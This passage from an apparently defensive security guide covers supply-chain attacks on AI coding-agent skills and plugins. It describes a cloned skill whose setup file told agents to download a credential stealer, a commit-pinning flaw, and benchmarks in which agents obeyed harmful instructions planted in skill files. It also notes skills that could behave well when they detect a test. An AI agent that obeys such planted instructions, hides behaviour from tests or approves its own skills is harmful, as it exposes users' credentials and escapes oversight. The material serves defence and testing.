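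AIR claims that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts. Nobody has independently confirmed this, and AIR was launching a managed skill marketplace at the time. Hoppe found the submission, its review and the skill file on GitHub, which confirms that the maintainers published the skill but not how many agents ran it. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that AIR's plugin has since been pulled, but Hoppe still found the file online in late September.

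A platform should treat any instructions that a skill fetches from outside its package as unreviewed. The reviewer can copy the page into the package, where the hash will cover it, and block the original address. If the skill needs live information, the agent can read the page as untrusted data in a session that can't install software or reach credentials.

### Cloned skills on skills.sh

In the campaign on skills.sh, attackers changed the package itself. Zenity's *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces it to an account that copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a similar organization name. The copies were harmless when they appeared on the marketplace on 5 July 2026. On 11 July, the attacker added a setup document with instructions for agents to download and run a program that steals credentials. The skills kept their names, install counts and rankings,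 and one of them was eighth on the marketplace's trending list that day.

The attacker put the harmful text in the setup document and left the main instruction files describing legitimate tasks. An agent opened the setup document only when it needed to install or start Paperclip, and a reviewer who read only SKILL.md would have missed the harmful text. Malicious code had also entered the surrounding repository on 6 July, five days before the skill documents changed. The hash therefore has to cover every file in the skill's folder, and the host needs a separate check on any software the skill installs.

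Zenity doesn't know how many people the attacker affected, since the 1.7 million total counts installs rather than users and combines the counters of several related skills, some of which referred to one another. It has stronger evidence of the harm, because its researchers ran the skills in a test environment and watched the program collect credentials.

Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and GitHub removed the reported listings and repositories within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity. By then the harmful instructions had been online for about three weeks. The same attacker published two malicious packages on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. Other researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. Removing the skills from the marketplace didn't delete copies on users' machines.

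A host that tied approval to the files would have stopped an installed skill from changing to the 11 July version without a new review. It wouldn't have helped anyone who first installed the skill after that date, unless their reviewer had read the setup document.

### Plugin4Shell

Version pinning is meant to prevent this kind of substitution. A marketplace reviews one commit, a saved state of a project in the version-control system Git, and records its hash so that agents install only that commit. In May 2026 AIR found that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned commit but didn't check which code they had received. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could make the request return different code while the pin still looked correct. AIR named the flaw Plugin4Shell.

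Unlike the AIR test skill, this was escalation, because unreviewed code received an approval given to other code. Users didn't have to do anything, because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, and each update repeated the faulty step. When the marketplace moved its pin to a new version, the substituted code could reach everyone who had the plugin installed.

AIR told the vendors in June. Their responses, as of the September reports, differed widely.

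| Agent | Response |
| - | - |
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix from Microsoft |
| Gemini CLI | No fix; Google retired the product and directed users to its newer agent, Antigravity |

IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports GitHub's reply that its platform already blocks the misleading names the attack depends on. AIR objected that Copilot also accepts plugins from other code-hosting services, some of which allow such names. Copilot users who install plugins only from GitHub therefore appear to be at much less risk from this flaw. A marketplace can't fully protect the others, because the missing check belongs in the agent.

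AIR had working demonstrations against all four agents, and the fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI support its account of the flaw. Its claim that the whole chain is "proven end to end" is weaker, because it combines Plugin4Shell with separate research that found, by AIR's own count, 925 hijacked skills that had reached 134,000 agents. That doesn't show that anyone used Plugin4Shell against real users.

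AIR's work concerned Claude Code plugins that a marketplace had pinned, which contradicts Red Hat's general statement in August that Claude Code plugins had no version pinning and no check on their content. Red Hat's warning may still apply to plugins whose marketplace entry doesn't name a commit. For those, Red Hat recommends installing from a tagged release instead of the latest code, and advises maintainers to prevent anyone from moving the tag.

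### Software beneath a pinned version

A plugin can stay at the reviewed version while the software it depends on changes. James Lagermann of Corelight found this in a server that gave coding assistants access to other tools. Over five weeks, the server ran with 15 different sets of supporting packages, although nobody had touched its configuration. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including one that handled encryption.

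The configuration named an exact release of the server, but the program that started it selected the supporting packages again each time it rebuilt the server's environment. The project had a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package, but the program didn't use it. Corelight then examined 35 such servers and found that the recommended installation for 23 of them could fetch new packages from a public collection on each launch, installation or build.

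The repair worked in Corelight's test. The team installed five servers once from their lock files, turned off update checks and started them directly. Over two weeks and 457 starts, the list of installed packages never changed. But when the team froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched, and some of those packages were important for security. Someone needs to review a frozen installation regularly. Every night, Lagermann checks the servers he maintains, and he updates any with a known vulnerability the next morning.

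### What signatures prove

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key or identity signed certain bytes and that the bytes haven't changed since. Newer systems add information about where the bytes came from. With trusted publishing, a package collection accepts a release only from a named repository and workflow, which authenticates with a short-lived credential that an attacker can't steal in advance. Provenance records describe how an automated system built the package. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, ties each signature to an identity and records it in a public log.

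All of this helps an investigator trace a bad release, and it stops an outsider from replacing a package in transit. It doesn't show that the software is safe, that anyone reviewed it or that it needs the authority it requests. The attacker in the Paperclip campaign used trusted publishing's short-lived credentials to put one of the malicious packages on PyPI. The public source code was harmless, but the workflow published files that the attacker had uploaded by hand. Pixee (2026), a security vendor, reports that a worm infected 169 packages in npm, the main JavaScript package collection, all with valid provenance records.

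A signature also can't cover what a remote service will return later. Red Hat notes that the operator of a tool server can change its responses without changing the plugin's repository. A platform can use signatures to reject packages from unknown publishers, but it still has to review the packages' contents and enforce its own limits.

### An update procedure

A host can apply these lessons by preparing each update away from the installed skill and activating it only after the checks.

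1. Download the new version to a folder from which the host doesn't load skills, and run nothing in it.
2. Calculate the hash of the files that arrived, and compare it with the hash of the version the reviewer approved. This is the check that was missing in Plugin4Shell.
3. Fetch supporting software only at the versions and hashes in the lock file.
4. Compare the old and new permission requests, along with any changes to instructions, scripts, automatic commands, tool servers and outside addresses.
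5. If the skill requests more authority, suspend it until someone with the right to grant that authority decides.
6. Activate the new files together, record the decision and keep the previous version in case the new one fails.

For example, the host might compare two versions of the release-notes skill like this:

| Request | Version 1 | Version 2 | Result |
| - | - | - | - |
| Read | Project history, pull requests | The same | No change |
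| Write | `RELEASE-NOTES.md` | The same | No change |
| Connect | Nothing | The company website | Wider |
| Credentials | None | Website publisher | Wider |

The host suspends the skill because two rows are wider. The developer can't approve the change alone because publishing is above the ceiling. The operator can decline version 2 and reactivate version 1. If version 2 also fixes a security flaw, however, it may be safer to leave the skill off.

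If version 2 had requested nothing new, the host would still need a fresh approval for the changed files, but a reviewer could renew the existing grant without involving whoever set the ceiling. The host should also compare what the skill does with what it requests. The cloned Paperclip skills could have kept the same list of permissions throughout, because agents usually let any skill use the shell and the network.

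Google's Chrome browser follows part of this procedure. If an extension's update adds permissions that require a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts them, so the user doesn't have to notice the change unprompted. But Chrome compares only permissions, so an extension that can already read every web page can start sending those pages to a new owner without triggering the rule. Skills need the additional check on content even more than extensions do, because most skills have no precise permission list to compare.

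### Skills the agent writes

An agent can also write its own skills, usually by saving the steps that worked so that it doesn't have to work them out again. Claude Code does this with `/verify`, a skill that builds and runs an application to confirm that a code change works. The version that comes with Claude Code runs only when the user types the command. If the project has no saved steps, that version works them out and saves them in the project's folder as a new skill, also called `verify`.

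According to Anthropic, a new skill saved at the top of the repository replaces the original, and later sessions and other agents follow it. Since version 2.1.286, Claude Code's built-in instructions also tell the agent to run a project's own `verify` skill before each commit, except for changes to documentation or tests, if the skill exists when the session starts. The original doesn't trigger this rule. A recipe that ran on request therefore runs routinely once the agent saves it, perhaps for the whole team if someone commits the file.

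A skill written by the agent is useful when its recipe is right, and the host's permission rules still apply to the commands in it. But the agent may have read a planted instruction, for example in a project's setup guide, during the session in which it wrote the recipe. If it copied a harmful step into the skill, an agent could carry out that step in a later session with more authority. The skill's header could also pre-approve tools, as any skill's header can in Claude Code.

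A new skill should therefore start with no more authority than the session that wrote it. Suppose that session had a ceiling of 2 and a later one has a ceiling of 3. Until someone approves the skill, its ceiling in the later session is min(2, 3) = 2. The same applies to its grants, so if the first session could read only one project, the skill can't read another. The default should be lower than this limit, because a session with permission prompts turned off may have almost unlimited authority, far more than a recipe for running tests needs.

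The agent also can't approve its own skill. The host has to reject an approval that arrives through the agent's tools, such as an edit to a settings file, and it shouldn't accept one from another copy of the same agent. Red Hat recommends that at least one other person review every change to a plugin, and warns that AI-assisted work often comes with a convincing description that may not match the change. The reviewer should read the skill, not just the agent's summary. A team can enforce this review by requiring a second person's approval for any change to its skills folder.

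Each later edit needs the same treatment. Claude Code revises the recorded `verify` skill when a step fails or turns out to be missing. The revision changes the hash, so the approval lapses and the skill returns to the lower of the two sessions' limits. Until a person has reviewed a skill, a team can add one line to its header to stop Claude Code from invoking it automatically. This works only if the agent can't remove the line.

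The host also has to check what kind of package the agent has written. In Claude Code, adding one configuration file to a skill's folder can turn the skill into a plugin with its own automatic commands and tool servers. In a project folder, this works only after the user has trusted the project, but the user may have done that before the agent wrote the file. Administrators can block plugins in skill folders, which lets an agent save instructions for later without giving itself commands that run automatically.

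## Reviewing a skill before installation and testing the limits

The reviewer of an update, or of a skill the agent has written, has to judge what the package could do once the agent loads it. The platform operator also has to know whether the host would stop it. Reviewing every skill carefully doesn't show that the host enforces its limit on what skills can do. Even if the host does enforce that limit, someone still has to decide what each skill may do within it.

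### Profiling what a package can do

A capability profile lists the kinds of action that a skill's files make possible, whatever the author intended. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, researchers from Metano Labs, Purdue University and VulNow profiled 6,309 skills from the marketplaces ClawHub and skillsmp in July and August 2026. They left out the most popular skills, which already get scrutiny, and those that nobody installs.

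A language model read every file of each skill, and four fixed checks looked for warning signs such as embedded passwords and invisible characters. The researchers also checked whether the software each skill depends on existed and whether the skill's author had specified an exact version of it. An agent then ran all but three of the skills in an isolated sandbox, and in most cases a model from another company assessed the record of the run. The researchers scored malicious intent separately from exposure, which measures how far a skill's capabilities reach.

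| Finding | Share of the 6,309 skills |
| - | - |
| Can run shell commands | About 50% |
| Can read files | 35% |
| Can write files | 31% |
| Can send data over the network | 31% |
| Can reach credentials | 13% |
| Has at least one of these or a similar capability | 70% |
| High or critical exposure | 26% |
| Judged malicious or suspicious | 5.4% |

Of the 1,621 skills with high or critical exposure, 1,306 had a benign verdict. A review that checks only for hostile authors would therefore pass four out of five of these skills. Many of them may need that much power, but the operator still has to decide which permissions to grant. The researchers suggest starting with skills that combine dangerous capabilities. Only 397 skills could both reach credentials and use the network, few enough for people to read by hand.

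The profiles also show that a skill's own `allowed-tools` list gives a reviewer little information. Only 770 of the 6,061 skills with a readable header listed any tools. The list understated what the package could do in 457 cases and overstated it in 304, and some lists did both. In Claude Code, an overstated list also removes permission prompts for tools the skill doesn't need.

Reading a skill's files and running the skill gave very different results. At least one method flagged 336 skills as threats, but both methods flagged only 11 of them. Half the skills could use a shell, yet only about one in twelve did so in testing, because a single session follows few of a skill's possible paths. Some setup scripts change the agent's configuration, but the test agent never ran them because no instruction mentions them. A profile therefore needs both methods, and a test run with no suspicious behavior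 is weak evidence that a skill is safe.

The verdicts also vary somewhat between scans. When the researchers rescanned 89 skills, 84% got the same verdict. Reviewers read 140 randomly chosen benign skills in full and found no missed threats, which still allows a miss rate of up to about 2.1%. At that rate, the 5,971 benign verdicts would include about 126 missed threats, compared with 338 flagged skills. The researchers don't report how many of the flagged skills are truly malicious, because human review of them was unfinished. Metano Labs built the scanner, and nobody outside the study has checked its labels.

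### Comparing a skill's actions with the user's request

A profile can't show whether a particular use of a capability was justified. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that tracks periods of focused work. A user asks for a chart of the last seven days. The skill should read local records and draw the chart, but it also sends the report to an outside messaging account, along with details of the machine and its command history. The same action could be right if another user asked for the report to be sent.

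SkillScope therefore judges each action *a* against a request *p*:

over-privileged(*a*, *p*) = sensitive(*a*) and [not authorized(*a*, *p*) or unnecessary(*a*, *p*)]

Sensitive actions include reading private data, sending data out, running commands and making lasting changes. An action is unnecessary if the task still succeeds without it. Under this strict rule, a sensible precaution, such as saving a backup the user didn't ask for, could count as over-privileged.

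To apply the rule, SkillScope does the following:

1. It maps the steps in SKILL.md and the operations in the scripts onto one graph that shows how each action depends on others.
2. It compares the actions with the skill's stated purpose and picks out those that don't fit.
3. It generates user requests from the graph, checks whether each request authorizes the suspect action, and runs the skill again without that action.
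4. It rewrites the skill so that a confirmed over-privileged action no longer happens by default, only when the task calls for it.

Wu and colleagues first tested SkillScope on 200 skills they had labeled by hand, half of them over-privileged. It scored 94.53% on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. That score corresponds to catching 95 of the 100 over-privileged skills and wrongly flagging 6 of the others. They then collected 110,046 skills from public marketplaces. Removing duplicates and unavailable ones left 68,312. SkillScope found suspect actions in 8,328 of these and confirmed over-privilege in 6,590, or 9.6% of the 68,312.

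That last figure may be too high. If SkillScope wrongly flagged 6% of acceptable skills across the whole collection, as it did in the labeled sample, false alarms would account for about 3,900 of the 6,590. Six errors among 100 skills are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but they leave a lot of doubt about how common over-privilege is.

The rewritten skills performed over-privileged actions 88.56% less often and still completed every legitimate task in the test. A platform can use these rewrites to reduce unnecessary actions, but they don't replace a grant or a sandbox, because the new conditions are part of the skill and the author's next version won't contain them. SkillScope also can't assess behavior that appears in neither the files nor the test runs, such as an attack through an unknown flaw in a supporting package.

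### The OWASP list as a checklist

OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (version 0.5, June 2026) lists ten risks. A reviewer can use the questions below to check a skill for each one.

| Risk | OWASP's severity | Question for the reviewer |
| - | - | - |
| Malicious skills | Critical | Who signed the package, and does any instruction or script do harm? |
| Supply-chain compromise | Critical | Does a hash fix every supporting package, including those that other packages bring in? |
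| Over-privileged skills | High | Does the request name only the files, addresses and tools the job needs? |
| Insecure metadata | High | Do the name, author and stated permissions match the contents? |
| Unsafe deserialization | High | Can the host read the skill's header and settings without running anything in them? |
| Weak isolation | High | Will the scripts run in a sandbox? |
| Update drift | Medium | Has the host recorded the hash, and who reviews new versions? |
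| Poor scanning | Medium | Did the scan cover the prose as well as the code, and did it include a test run? |
| No governance | Medium | Is the skill in an inventory, and can someone remove it everywhere? |
| Cross-platform reuse | Medium | If the skill came from another platform, has anyone rechecked its permissions? |

Deserialization means turning a text file into objects a program can use. Some parsers can run code while they do this, so code in a hostile header could run before the host has checked any permission. Using a parser that accepts only plain data prevents this.

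The severity ratings are OWASP's judgments, not measurements, and a risk rated "Medium" can matter more on a particular platform. For example, a company that already runs every skill in a sandbox but has no inventory may gain most from the governance question. *Beyond Maliciousness* sorted its exposure findings by this list, and over-privileged skills and supply-chain compromise accounted for more than four-fifths of them, so those two questions probably deserve the most time.

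Deserialization, isolation, update drift and governance depend mainly on the platform, so no skill can pass those checks on its own. Most skills lack a permission manifest, so the reviewer often has to write one before judging whether a skill has more permissions than it needs. OWASP warns against relying solely on a scanner that is itself a skill, because some skills that posed as scanners were malicious.

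### Running a suspicious skill in isolation

Disguised skills evade many scanners that only read their files. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SkillDetonate, a system that runs each skill in a sandbox and judges it by its effects. A skill can hide its instructions, but to steal a password it still has to read the password and send it somewhere.

When the skill opens a protected file, SkillDetonate supplies a unique marker in place of the real contents, so the model never receives the secret. It then tracks the marker through files, programs, network connections and the model's own text. Because the marker is unique, any later use of it must come from that file. SkillDetonate reports a violation if marked data goes to an unapproved address, or if the skill writes outside its permitted folders or runs a program from an untrusted source. If the skill writes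 new instructions for itself during the run, SkillDetonate has the agent follow those too.

Help Net Security reported detection rates of 97% on synthetic attacks and 87% on real malicious skills, with about 2% false positives. The paper shows that these figures come from different samples.

| Test | Sample | Result |
| - | - | - |
| Synthetic attacks, original and two disguised forms | 450 versions | 96.7% detected |
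| A third disguise, from other researchers | The same attacks | 89.3% detected |
| Real malicious skills, original and two disguised forms | 622 skills | 87.3% detected |
| Harmless skills, original and two disguised forms | 150 versions | 2.0% wrongly flagged |

The false-positive rate is the least certain number. It is based on three errors among 150 versions, three each of about 50 synthetic skills. Even if all 150 were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.4% to 5.7%. The researchers didn't measure false positives on real harmless skills, which are more varied.

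SkillDetonate's 87.3% detection rate also excludes 81 of the 703 real malicious skills in the collection, because the researchers couldn't reproduce the effects of these skills in a single Linux sandbox. They argue that this makes their result a lower bound. But a marketplace would receive such skills too, and if SkillDetonate missed all 81, its detection rate would be about 77%.

Most misses happened because the test agent read the harmful instruction but didn't follow it. Other attacks needed a live server or an account that the sandbox lacked, and a few runs exceeded the 900-second limit. An attacker could exploit the first weakness by writing a skill that behaves well when it detects signs of a test. More realistic sandboxes and repeated runs would help, but testing can't rule out harmful behavior on paths the runs didn't cover.

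When the researchers stopped following the data and judged each sensitive action on its own, false positives rose from 2% to 16%, while detection hardly changed. The whole process takes about 153 seconds per skill. That is acceptable for one installation, but reviewing 10,000 skills in a single sandbox would take almost 18 days.

### What a flag means when malicious skills are rare

Suppose a marketplace holds 10,000 skills, of which 100 are malicious. At 87% detection, the scanner catches 87 and misses 13. At a 2% false-positive rate, it also flags 198 of the 9,900 harmless skills. The share of flagged skills that are malicious is:

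87 / (87 + 198) ≈ 31%

Harmless skills outnumber malicious ones 99 to 1, so more than two-thirds of the flags are wrong even though the scanner is right about nearly every harmless skill.

The example assumes that 1% of skills are malicious and that both error rates carry over to this marketplace. It applies a detection rate from real skills alongside a false-positive rate from synthetic ones. It also assumes one scan per skill and attackers who don't adjust to the scanner. The result changes a lot with the first two assumptions:

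| Malicious skills in 10,000 | False-positive rate | Caught | Missed | Harmless skills flagged | Flags that are correct |
| - | - | - | - | - | - |
| 100 (1%) | 2% | 87 | 13 | 198 | 31% |
| 30 (0.3%, ESET's share) | 2% | 26 | 4 | 199 | 12% |
| 540 (5.4%, as in *Beyond Maliciousness*) | 2% | 470 | 70 | 189 | 71% |
| 100 (1%) | 5.7% | 87 | 13 | 564 | 13% |

A flag should therefore send the skill to a human reviewer, not automatically ban its author. If each of the 285 flagged skills in the first row takes half an hour to read, review would take about 143 hours, compared with 5,000 hours to read every skill without the scanner.

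Only 13 of the 9,715 skills that pass are malicious, or about 1 in 750, compared with 1 in 100 among all skills. A company that installs 200 randomly chosen skills that pass would still have roughly a 23% chance of getting at least one malicious skill.

### Whether the model refuses

If a malicious skill passes review, the agent's model may still refuse its instructions. Two benchmarks measured how often models refuse. The results help an operator choose a model, but they don't show whether a host enforces its limits.

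*Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) added harmful instructions to 23 otherwise legitimate skills and combined them with ordinary user tasks to make 202 test cases. In 76 cases the instruction was plainly harmful, such as deleting the user's files. In the other 126, whether it was harmful depended on context. For example, copying each edited document to an outside server is a sensible backup if the company runs the server, but it leaks the documents if a stranger does.

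The researchers ran the context-dependent cases with no policy, with a policy that authorized the action, and with one that forbade it. The agents were Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, with models from 2025 and early 2026. Without a policy, agents carried out between 41% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 79% (Gemini 3 Flash) of the context-dependent instructions. Some of these actions might have been acceptable, so the results with a policy are more informative.

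Across three of the models, agents carried out an average of 46.8% of the instructions with no policy and 26.1% when a policy forbade them. When a policy authorized the action, the rate was 43.1%, although agents should have complied every time. Policy text in the prompt therefore influenced the agents but did not reliably stop or permit actions. If the attacker could also change the skill's description, the rate under the forbidding policy rose to 43.7%. The model receives the description before the user's task, so a reviewer should read it as carefully as the skill's instructions.

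For the plainly harmful instructions, the researchers also tried five positions in the skill file and counted an attack as successful if any of the five worked.

| Model | One attempt | Best of five positions |
| - | - | - |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 72.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 63.9% |
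| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% |

The two columns use different sets of attacks and different models as judges, so the gaps are only approximate, but for most of the models, an attacker who could try again did better. Attacks hidden in a script also worked more often than those written in SKILL.md, by 18 percentage points for context-dependent instructions and 9 for plainly harmful ones. The agent often ran the script without reading it.

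Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, ran a larger but narrower test in August. They worked with Transurban, a toll-road company that was considering coding agents. They took 471 harmful commands from a public collection for security testing and had six language models each write an innocent description of every command. The resulting 2,826 skill files each presented a command as routine setup. Gemini CLI and Qwen Code then had to build a small web application in a project that contained one of the files. Both agents ran with every action approved automatically and a limit of 120 seconds.

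Across 5,629 completed runs, the researchers counted Gemini CLI as exploited in 95.5% to 96.1% of its runs and Qwen Code in 71.6% to 74.0%. The agents explicitly recognized the attack in only 2% of all runs. Most of the other attacks that failed did so because the agent overlooked the setup step or never committed to it. Qwen Code was exploited less often by commands that sent data out, at 38.5% compared with 95.5% for Gemini CLI.

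A run counts as exploited in these rates if the agent said it would run the command. An independent check confirmed that a harmful command had run in only one of the 5,629 runs. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the time limit and the restrictive sandbox, not to caution by the agents. They may be right, but the test can't show how many commands would have run with more time. The result is evidence that the two agents rarely recognize this kind of attack, but it doesn't measure how often damage occurs.

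Even stated intent was hard to score. Three small language models voted on each run, and for Qwen Code their separate estimates were 22%, 72% and 95%. Only one person reviewed the disputed runs, and that review gave an overall estimate of 70.9%, close to the majority vote. All the files used the same kind of disguise and all the runs used the same task, so the narrow range for each agent doesn't cover other attacks.

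### A test plan for the platform

To test the platform's limits, the operator has to take the model's judgment out of the test, because a refusal by the model can hide a missing limit. The simplest way is to replace the model with a small program that issues every test call. If the host blocks a call, the limit worked. The operator can then repeat the tests with real models to see how the whole system behaves.

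The tests should run on a separate machine with dummy credentials, a marked file in place of private data and a server that the operator controls. Using the release-notes skill with a ceiling of 2, the basic plan looks like this:

| Test | What the test does | Expected result |
| - | - | - |
| Request above the ceiling | The skill requests level 4, then tries to send the marked file to the test server | The ceiling stays at 2, the host refuses without offering an approval, and the server receives nothing |
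| Missing rating | The test adds a tool that has no entry in the risk table and calls it | The host refuses or sends the tool for review, and a user's click can't enable it |
| Settings change | The skill tries to add an allow rule to the host's settings, once through the host's file tool and once from a script | The settings file has the same hash afterward, and the next session has the same rules |
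| Delegation | The skill asks a second skill to read a dummy credential that only the second may read | The second skill gets no more than the caller's authority, so the read fails |
| Wider update | Version 2 requests the company website and a credential | The host suspends the skill, runs nothing from version 2 and doesn't carry over the old approval |
| Unreadable policy | The operator damages the policy file, then restores it and removes the host's right to read it | Both times, the host refuses to start or keeps the last valid policy, and reports the error |

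The last test needs both parts because Claude Code refuses to start in the first case and can start without the policy in the second. If the policy comes from a server, the operator should also cut the connection to that server on a machine with no saved copy of the policy.

Each test needs two additional runs. In the first, the operator switches the limit off. The forbidden effect should now happen, and if it doesn't, the test is faulty and its earlier pass is meaningless. In the second, the operator grants the permission, and the same action should succeed. *Skill-Inject* is the source of this second check, since it also counts refusing an authorized action as a failure. The settings test skips the second run because no skill should ever be able to change those rules.

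The operator should repeat the plan after every update to the host, the model or the policy, since any of these can change the results.

### What to measure

The most important count is the number of forbidden effects that were completed. The operator should check the target to see whether the file changed, the server received the data or the account gained a permission. An agent's statement that it will comply or that it refused doesn't show whether the effect occurred. If the host blocks a call the model tried to make, the operator should record an attempt but no effect. A growing number of attempts still deserves attention, because it shows how much the platform depends on that one limit.

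The operator also has to count how many benign tasks the agent finishes, because a host that refuses everything would produce no forbidden effects. These should include tasks that resemble the attacks, such as sending a file to an approved server. In SkillGuard's tests, Codex completed a fifth fewer legitimate tasks when SkillGuard was protecting it.

The third count is the number of approvals the host requests. Suppose two hosts both have no forbidden effects and finish 190 of 200 benign tasks, but one shows 40 prompts and the other 900. The second is likely to be less safe in daily use, because people stop reading that many prompts. Testers should therefore record who or what answered the prompts. A tester who refuses every harmful request simulates a perfectly attentive user, while automatic approval simulates one who pays no attention. Running the plan both ways shows how much of the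 protection comes from people.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the operator runs 300 independent trials and sees no forbidden effect. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest failure rate consistent with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes that chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

The platform could therefore still fail about once in 100 trials, which would mean about 100 failures a day on a host that handles 10,000 such actions daily. The upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, if none of them fail, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials. The same formula gives the 2.1% bound for the 140 benign skills in *Beyond Maliciousness*.

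The trials have to be independent and resemble real use. Sending an identical call through the same permission code 300 times counts as one trial, because fixed code gives the same answer each time. The operator needs to test different tools, paths, commands and skills, in roughly the proportions that will occur on the platform, and the bound covers only that mix.

A low failure rate in random tests doesn't carry over to an attacker, who chooses which commands to run. Suppose one in every 1,000 ways of writing a command gets past a deny rule. A random test of 300 commands would miss the gap 74% of the time, and the operator would then report a failure rate below 1%. An attacker who finds a form that works can use it on every attempt, so the rule fails every time. The attacker can search for the gap on a private copy of the host, where failed attempts carry no penalty and raise no alarm.

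Repeated attempts help an attacker even without such a search. If a limit fails on 1% of tries and the tries are independent, 300 tries give about a 95% chance of at least one success. In practice, the tries may not be independent. In *Skill-Inject*, one attempt worked 42.7% of the time on GPT-5.2-Codex, so five independent attempts should have succeeded about 94% of the time, but the best of five reached only 61.1%. The two tests used different attacks, but the gap suggests that some attacks nearly never work on a given model while others nearly always do, and an attacker needs to find only one of the latter.

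For attacks of this sort, the operator needs people who know the host's rules and have time to look for a way around them. These testers report the routes they tried and the gaps they found, rather than a percentage, and the operator turns each gap into a permanent test after repairing it. The operator can also make a stronger case for a fixed limit by checking how it is enforced than by running any number of trials. If the agent's account can't write to the policy file, for example, the operator can confirm that from the file's permissions and the account's rights, and then use the tests to look for routes that this check didn't cover.
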